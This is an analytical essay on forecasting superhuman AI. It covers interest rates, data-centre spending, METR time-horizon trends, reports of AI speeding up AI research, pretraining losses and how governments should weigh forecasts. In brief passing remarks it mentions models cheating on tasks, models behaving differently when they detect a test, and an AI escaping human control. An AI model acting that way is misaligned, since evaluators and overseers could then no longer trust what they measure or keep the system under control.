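### What interest rates reveal

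Investors lose money when they are wrong, whether or not anybody scores their forecasts. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates.

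The size of the effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose people's consumption normally grows by 2% a year, and an extra dollar is worth less to them in proportion to how much they consume. In ten years they will consume 22% more, so a dollar then is worth 82 cents to them now, leaving aside impatience. If superhuman AI makes them ten times as rich instead, a dollar then is worth only 10 cents. With a 20% chance of the AI future, the average is

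0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 10 = 67.6 cents.

That is about 18% less than 82 cents, so a ten-year bond must pay roughly two percentage points more each year to attract buyers. If AI kills everyone, the dollar is worth nothing, so the average is 65.6 cents and the rate rises by slightly more. Interest rates therefore rise whether people expect AI to go well or badly, whereas share prices could rise or fall.

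Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that interest rates in early 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting superhuman AI within the next few decades. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, they found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster economic growth, as the argument requires.

Low interest rates are better evidence about what investors believed than about AI. Few bond traders had studied the question, and an investor who had could not easily move the market alone. She would have had to bet on rising rates, perhaps for years, and pay to hold the position. Rates also depend on government borrowing and central banks, so a rise of two percentage points wouldn't prove that investors had changed their minds about AI.

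Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by examining US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases had convinced investors that enormous growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. Investors may have found the new models disappointing, or concluded that extreme outcomes of either kind were less likely. But the study covers few releases, all from before the acceleration that METR reported, so its results don't show what investors think now.

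### What spending on data centres reveals

Companies building data centres are also risking money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. At that rate it would take 13 years to earn as much as it has committed, so its leaders must expect much more revenue.

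A company could make these spending commitments without expecting AI ever to surpass the best human experts, because a useful product that sells very well could justify them. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. Four more quarters at that rate would bring its revenue to about $300 billion a year, and the commitments would then equal three years' revenue.

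A company can also bet on superhuman AI without thinking it likely. If a data centre costs $100 billion and would return $1 trillion if superhuman AI arrives and nothing otherwise, it is worth building whenever the probability of superhuman AI is above 10%. Fear of rivals lowers the threshold further, because a company that doesn't invest may lose its existing business if its rivals succeed. Shareholders and lenders also share the losses if the bet fails.

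Spending is therefore good evidence that company leaders mean what they say about rapid growth in demand. It is much weaker evidence for the dates they give for powerful AI, because a leader who expects it in 2027 and one who expects only a very profitable AI office assistant might sign the same contract.

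## Do benchmarks and trend lines avoid the need for judgment?

Benchmarks and trend lines reduce the role of judgment in forecasting superhuman AI, but they don't eliminate it. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, the curve to fit to the results and the score that counts as superhuman, and those choices can move the forecast by years. The measurements are still useful. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the participants' median forecasts failed to beat a rule that simply extended past trends.

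### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters of AI often extrapolate METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. The current procedure is described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI model then tries every task six times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

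chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4. If b is 1, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on 12-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of solving every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

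People make decisions throughout this procedure. METR's staff choose the software that lets each model use its tools, and reviewers decide whether a model cheated. METR sometimes uses experts' estimates when it lacks reliable human times.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast by about five months, which is tolerable in a forecast several years long. But if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler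 had to ask METR for the data needed to check this.

### What the horizon leaves out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects this reading. The tasks it tests are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs depend on other people, earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task in its suite is roughly what a new hire could do in two hours. Models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR scored the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

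Superhuman AI would also need to be good at nearly everything, not just software. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several factors of ten. If some necessary ability has a horizon 100 times shorter than software's, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 27 months at a four-month doubling time or 47 months at a seven-month one. Anyone who extrapolates from software has to judge whether such an ability exists.

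Equal steps on the graph may not be equal gains either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal steps as a thermometer does, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. This makes it harder to say what a model with a one-month horizon could do, though a forecaster can still ask when the horizon will reach a month.

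### One chart, several dates

In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The time until the horizon reaches some target is

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

Suppose a forecaster thinks the decisive point comes when AI can do tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 5.75 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, AI will reach that level after 23 months, in April 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the average METR gives for 2019 to 2025, AI will reach it in September 2029. A second forecaster might require tasks that take a year, or 2,000 hours, which adds 3.6 doublings.

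| Starting point | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| About 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |

The last row uses METR's newest figures. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizons are normally based on a 50% success rate, so the standard of reliability in this row is probably lower than in the other two.

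Even rounding affects the dates in the table. METR (2026) gives the long-run doubling time as 196 days and rounds it to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. Using 196 days moves the latest date from October 2031 to May 2031.

The dates range from mid-2027 to late 2031 depending on the threshold, and no measurement can determine which threshold is right. Kokotajlo lowered the threshold for an Automated Coder from three years to one, which removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent rate.

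Choosing the growth rate also takes judgment. In January 2026, the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By November the horizon was around 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. A four-month doubling time would have been almost exactly right, but in January she could not have known that the faster rate would last.

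Forecasters also have to choose the shape of the curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the results from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, so small differences in the data could lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. Someone who expects AI to speed up AI research will draw a curve steeper than an exponential. Past results can't show which of these curves will be right about 2028.

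### Do test scores track real work?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used in May. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than any task tested, so the estimate depends mostly on the formula. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were also close to saturation, according to the discussion that wunan started.

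METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. One reason is that timing people on long tasks requires so much skilled work. Timing five people on a single one-month task takes 835 hours, and timing them on a one-year task takes five years of work. As AI approaches the thresholds in the table, METR will have to rely more on estimates of how long people would need.

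Contamination can also make a benchmark misleading. If the test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, the model may remember solutions instead of finding them. METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires outside companies that run open models for these tests not to retain the data. This makes memorization less likely, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar tasks and raise its score more than its general ability.

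The biggest doubt is whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. Naam converted an index of test scores into a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times the horizon OpenAI estimated from its own internal use (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

The comparison is too harsh on METR, because the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. It is more than eight times the 3.1 hours reported in May, whereas a four-month doubling time would only have doubled that figure. METR's measured figure is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Employees may also ask for things that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses.

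A factor of 15 still matters. A horizon of 12 minutes in October 2026 would not reach one-month tasks until about the beginning of 2030, even if it doubled every four months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in such extrapolations.

Another OpenAI figure points to a similar gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's AI agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. On METR's tasks, models achieve a similar success rate at the length of a work week, which is 10 to 20 times longer. OpenAI's agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), so any single figure for how well AI does research depends on the mix of work it covers.

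METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics. The software trend is a good guide to superhuman AI if skill at checkable tasks spreads to other work. Otherwise, the trend could continue for years while AI remains poor at choosing what to research.

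### Asking people how much AI helps them

Companies can avoid artificial tasks by asking their staff how much faster AI makes them, but the answers are weak data too. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial felt about 20% faster with AI but took 19% longer. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would have taken them 71 minutes with it, but they would have thought it took 48, an error of a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to the median speed-up of 2 that Anthropic's heaviest users reported would reduce it to about 1.3. The right correction today may be quite different, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker. But if people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all, we should put little trust in their estimates of how much it helps.

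Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

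Sample size matters a lot when a company wants to show that something is not happening. If 18% of staff would say that AI can replace a researcher, there is a 5% chance that 15 people picked at random will all say it can't.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

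METR's later pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured results instead of impressions. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is much better evidence than a survey, but it comes from one task whose result a computer could score, and the gain for research as a whole is probably smaller. The study also compares a newer model with an older one, not AI with no AI.

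Measures of output also take judgment to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to infer from this how much research had sped up, and some colleagues disagreed with his assumptions. One commenter pointed out that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every result still needs the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the number of results. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that engineers write more code per result or that the other work has also sped up. Research would be eight times as fast only if the other work had sped up too.

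### What the companies and METR reported in autumn 2026

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

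On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim does not establish how often the system succeeds. OpenAI's November follow-up reported data on internal use, including a 46% success rate on much shorter tasks.

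Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

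Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports findings that METR published on November 5, after an unpaid 11-week investigation of Anthropic that included interviews with about 15 employees. The main public measurement was Anthropic's internal index of test results, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4.

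Most of the METR staff involved judged that progress had doubled in speed for well-specified tasks, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, which would mean it was speeding up progress by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.5.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This only partly answers Tadepalli's point about computing power for experiments.

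The choice of trend line matters here too. Anthropic's scores could reflect a lasting increase in the rate of improvement or a single jump when it introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than its predecessors. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could fit a single jump, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with several other lines and favours a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. The index gains about 29 points a year on METR's line, but will gain about 15 if growth has returned to the old rate after a single jump.

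Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026 was below 4%.

Someone who trusted that model completely should have been slow to believe METR. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up with probability 0.6 if it was real and 0.1 if it wasn't. In 1,000 such cases, the speed-up is real in 40, and METR reports it in 24 of those. It isn't real in the other 960, but METR still reports it in 96. Only 24 of the 120 reports are correct, so a report raises the probability that the speed-up is real from 4% to just 20%. Getting much higher would require doubting the model or trusting METR more than this, and both are matters of judgment.

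Lifland and colleagues got their median of February 2027 by keeping the model's equations and selecting the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median assumes that estimate is right and doesn't measure how likely that is. It also relies on the model's rarest outcomes, at a time when the group was looking for reasons the model had failed. When they also required the simulated futures to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later.

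They checked the result with simpler methods. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. These dates agree fairly closely, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because several of the methods use data from the same company and the last one uses self-reports.

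### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI released another kind of measurement on November 22. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51.

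Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 because he wants companies to base shared safety standards on this measure. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these 13 models. On OpenAI code that the models hadn't trained on, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the right token used to grow by about 2% a year and now grows by 17%.

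Human research could also explain this apparently strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, the gains from two years of human research could have appeared all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing than this one.

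The loss also doesn't reflect most of the progress made before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

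By early December the measures seemed to disagree, because OpenAI's losses had broken with their old trend while two indices of ability had not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note that tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem. A forecaster who relies on the losses will see a sevenfold acceleration that the indices don't show.

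Google DeepMind's position also became less clear. According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said in an interview published on November 29 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. This may be consistent with the October report. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the research while progress stays at the same pace. Alternatively, the company may have learned something new, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without more data.

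### Relying on people who have seen the data

Outsiders can't examine the best evidence about AI's effect on AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is redacted, and it gives Anthropic's reason, which is that the information could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to treat METR's conclusion as expert testimony and ask how likely METR would have been to reach it if the true speed-up were small.

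Several facts count in METR's favour. It took no payment, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed. But METR depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models. It also had only limited access to Anthropic's systems, and a company can mislead an evaluator by choosing what to show, even if it falsifies nothing.

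Other people's agreement with METR is weaker evidence than it seems. Although Cotra works there, she hadn't seen the unredacted report when she wrote that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. She did her own analysis of the evidence METR had been able to publish.

Full access wouldn't end the disagreement either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also quite unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's threshold leaves room for this uncertainty, since the company can meet it by either *observing* or *expecting* progress, plausibly due to AI, at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate. Anthropic had the most data, but when it announced in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, it cited what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current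 ones.

### How outsiders could check

METR already lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which is useful. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer who has read both can say whether the redacted parts change the conclusion. But readers still have to trust the reviewer, so it would help if a second team, chosen by someone other than the company, examined the same evidence and wrote down its estimate before seeing the first team's.

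Investigators could also turn their conclusions into predictions that outsiders can score. If METR's trend line is right, Anthropic's index will rise by about 14 or 15 points in the next six months, compared with seven or eight at the old rate. Outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's internal index, so the prediction should also cover public tests of released models.

Companies could make their measurements comparable by reporting the loss per character on the same unpublished text. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on December 4, less than two weeks after OpenAI published its own. But loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another splits it into 80 with an average loss of 1.25,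 both have a total loss of 100 and predict the passage equally well.

Secrecy about old models matters less as rivals catch up, so Anthropic could agree now to release the redacted evidence after a year or two. The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the evidence today to prove later that nobody had altered it. A hash is a short code that anyone can compute from a document, and it changes if even one word does. Readers could then compare what METR wrote in 2026 with what it had seen.

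## How strong must a forecast be before a government acts on it?

A government needs a stronger forecast to justify a drastic measure than a modest one, so no single probability of superhuman AI can serve as the threshold for every policy. A 10% chance may be enough to justify inspecting AI companies but far too low to justify closing them. People can therefore support the same policy even if they disagree widely about the probability, and agreeing about it doesn't guarantee that they will want the same policy.

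### A simple threshold

Suppose there is a probability p that superhuman AI will cause a loss L. A measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − r)L. The measure is worth taking if C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to

p > C / (rL).

Suppose the measure costs 1 and the loss is 100. The threshold is 5% if the measure removes a fifth of the loss (r = 0.2) and 50% if it removes a fiftieth (r = 0.02).

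| Probability of the loss | Expected saving if r = 0.2 | Expected saving if r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 12 | 1.2 |

Both measures cost 1, so people with any of the three probability estimates should accept the first, but only those who estimate 60% should accept the second. Better forecasts would help the government decide on the second measure but wouldn't change its decision on the first.

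However, p is the probability of the *loss*, and most of the forecasts in the news are probabilities that superhuman AI will *arrive*. Suppose forecasters put the chance of arrival between 10% and 60%, and all think that superhuman AI would have a 10% chance of causing the loss if it arrived. Then p ranges from 1% to 6%, and only forecasters who put arrival above 50% should accept even the first measure. A government would still need to estimate how likely the harm was even if it knew exactly when superhuman AI would arrive.

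The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. If L is 100,000 instead of 100, the threshold for the second measure falls from 50% to 0.05%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. With a large enough loss, the decision depends on whether p is 0.01% or 0.1%, and nobody has a track record showing they can tell such small probabilities apart.

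### What the formula leaves out

A government needs to know both how likely an event is and how much its action would change that likelihood. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials who are given a 20% chance of some event still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

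A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay used the example of an asteroid to show how people can misread a forecast that assumes human action. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it, so a forecast that included their efforts would give a lower risk of extinction. It would be a mistake to conclude from the low number that nobody needs to prepare, since the number is low because the forecast assumes people will prepare.

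A measure can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, r is negative, and no forecast, however high, could justify the restriction. Another reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

Acting on a forecast can help make it true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the growth of computing power and became a schedule that chip companies felt they had to keep. If a government announces that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028, it may encourage companies and rival governments to build it faster.

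Some measures take years to set up, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their recommendations would come too late if the shortest credible timelines are right. Suppose a forecaster gives the loss a 60% chance within five years, with half of that chance in the first two. If a new inspection agency needs two years to start work, only the 30% chance of a loss after that counts in its favour. A more alarming forecast, one that puts the loss sooner, can therefore weaken the case for a slow measure. Some measures are also hard to undo, which strengthens the case for waiting to learn more.

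Finally, the formula adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears or receives them. Large companies can afford to comply with industry-wide rules more easily than start-ups can. A ban on releasing models openly would mainly burden people who use or build on open models, while its protection would extend to everyone.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this unequal burden is a reason to hold governments to a higher standard than private forecasters. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds. A government that restricts what people may do has to explain why, and if it relies on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply the explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable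 people can reject. They have already argued that forecasts of extinction lack grounds that reasonable people could not reject.

They don't apply this standard to everything. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions, and they consider full justification less critical for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption. They place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and they say anyone who demanded restrictions because the risk was *low* would have to answer the same questions.

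The principle persuasively describes what governments owe the people they restrict. It is less helpful when acting and not acting both impose something on people who object. Someone who reasonably believes that a new AI system could kill her has no say in whether a company builds it. A government that lets the company go ahead is also relying on a belief that she rejects.

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid much of this problem by choosing policies that are useful whatever the risk. Such a measure has a benefit B even if the feared loss never comes, so it is worth taking if B + prL > C. When B alone is larger than C, the threshold is zero. For example, a hospital that can recover quickly from a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a superhuman AI or a person.

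Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, develop this into a broader programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. They therefore want governments to strengthen society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, and to reform institutions. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make testing faster and more efficient, rather than treating slow trials as proof that AI won't matter much.

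This approach relies very little on forecasters, which is its main advantage. But the measures everyone can accept may do the least about the outcome that only some people expect. Faster drug trials and well-protected hospitals, for example, would do little against an AI system that had escaped human control. One reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is *high*.

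### Testing the experts first

Governments sometimes restrict people's freedom based on expert judgment. The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, and officials had to decide which parts of the island people could enter. Nobody could calculate what the volcano would do next, so the scientists advising them pooled their judgments using a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Researchers have also used Cooke's method to study the consequences of nuclear accidents.

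Cooke's method weights each expert by their answers to test questions from their own field. The analysts know the correct answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The correct answer should therefore fall below the range on 5% of questions, between the bottom of the range and the median on 45%, between the median and the top of the range on 45%, and above the range on 5%.

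The analysts then calculate two scores for each expert. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. *Information* is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and they can exclude anyone whose accuracy is too low.

Suppose two experts each give ranges for the answers to ten questions. The truth falls below the first expert's range once, in the lower part four times and in the upper part five times. This is close to what a calibrated expert would get, and the accuracy score is about 0.68. The second expert gives much narrower ranges, but the truth falls below them three times and above them three times, so her accuracy score is about 0.002. Even if her information score is three times as high as the first expert's, she gets less than 1% of the total weight,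 because overconfidence lowers an expert's weight far more than precision can raise it.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies. The weighted combination beat a simple average of the experts in 32 of them, but the same questions had determined the weights, which made the test too easy. They then set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored the result on the rest. The weighted combination still won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. It won because it was more informative, although it was somewhat less well calibrated than the simple average. Both tests used questions with known answers, whereas analysts can rarely check the answers to the questions that the government wanted to ask.

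Analysts could draw on many test questions about AI, such as next quarter's benchmark scores, the cost of computing or the share of companies using AI. AI companies could also supply unpublished results. OpenAI's pretraining losses, for example, would have made excellent questions for outside experts before the company released them in November. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers relative to superforecasters. Cooke's method could provide one for forecasts of this kind.

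But the choice of questions could decide which group does better. In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts beat the superforecasters on AI but not overall. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing past research, would put more trust in the superforecasters. The researchers would probably do better on a panel tested only on AI benchmarks, but might not on one tested on how quickly people adopt new technology.

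The accuracy score also treats the questions as independent, so someone who underestimated AI progress in 2025 would have been marked down many times for a single mistake. Analysts could reduce this problem by drawing questions from several years and from subjects that don't all depend on how fast models improve.

Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions, works better for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do next year than for forecasting the arrival of superhuman AI. A volcanologist can be tested on the same sort of physical process as the next eruption, but no test question resembles the arrival of superhuman AI. Forecasts of next year's capabilities may be enough for a government that is deciding what to inspect.

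### Can a government wait for better evidence?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

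The report shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. In February it estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR measured 3.1 hours at an 80% success rate. The two figures may not use the same standard of reliability, but a government that relied on the February figure for a year would have badly underestimated the agents. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed.

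Suppose a measure costs 1 and would reduce a loss of 100 by 5%, so it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 20%. If the government thinks the probability is 25%, its expected gain from acting now is 0.25 × 5 − 1 = 0.25.

Suppose that research over the next year will show, with equal chances, that the true probability is either 50% or zero. If the government waits, it will act only if the probability is 50%, where it gains 0.5 × 5 − 1 = 1.5. Its expected gain from waiting is half of that, or 0.75, which is three times the expected gain from acting now. Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 40% of the measure's effect.

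All of this depends on the research happening. If nobody learns anything during the year, the government's estimate will still be 25% and it will have lost a year. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this is a real danger, because a government that demands strong evidence before it regulates may never pass the rules that would produce that evidence.

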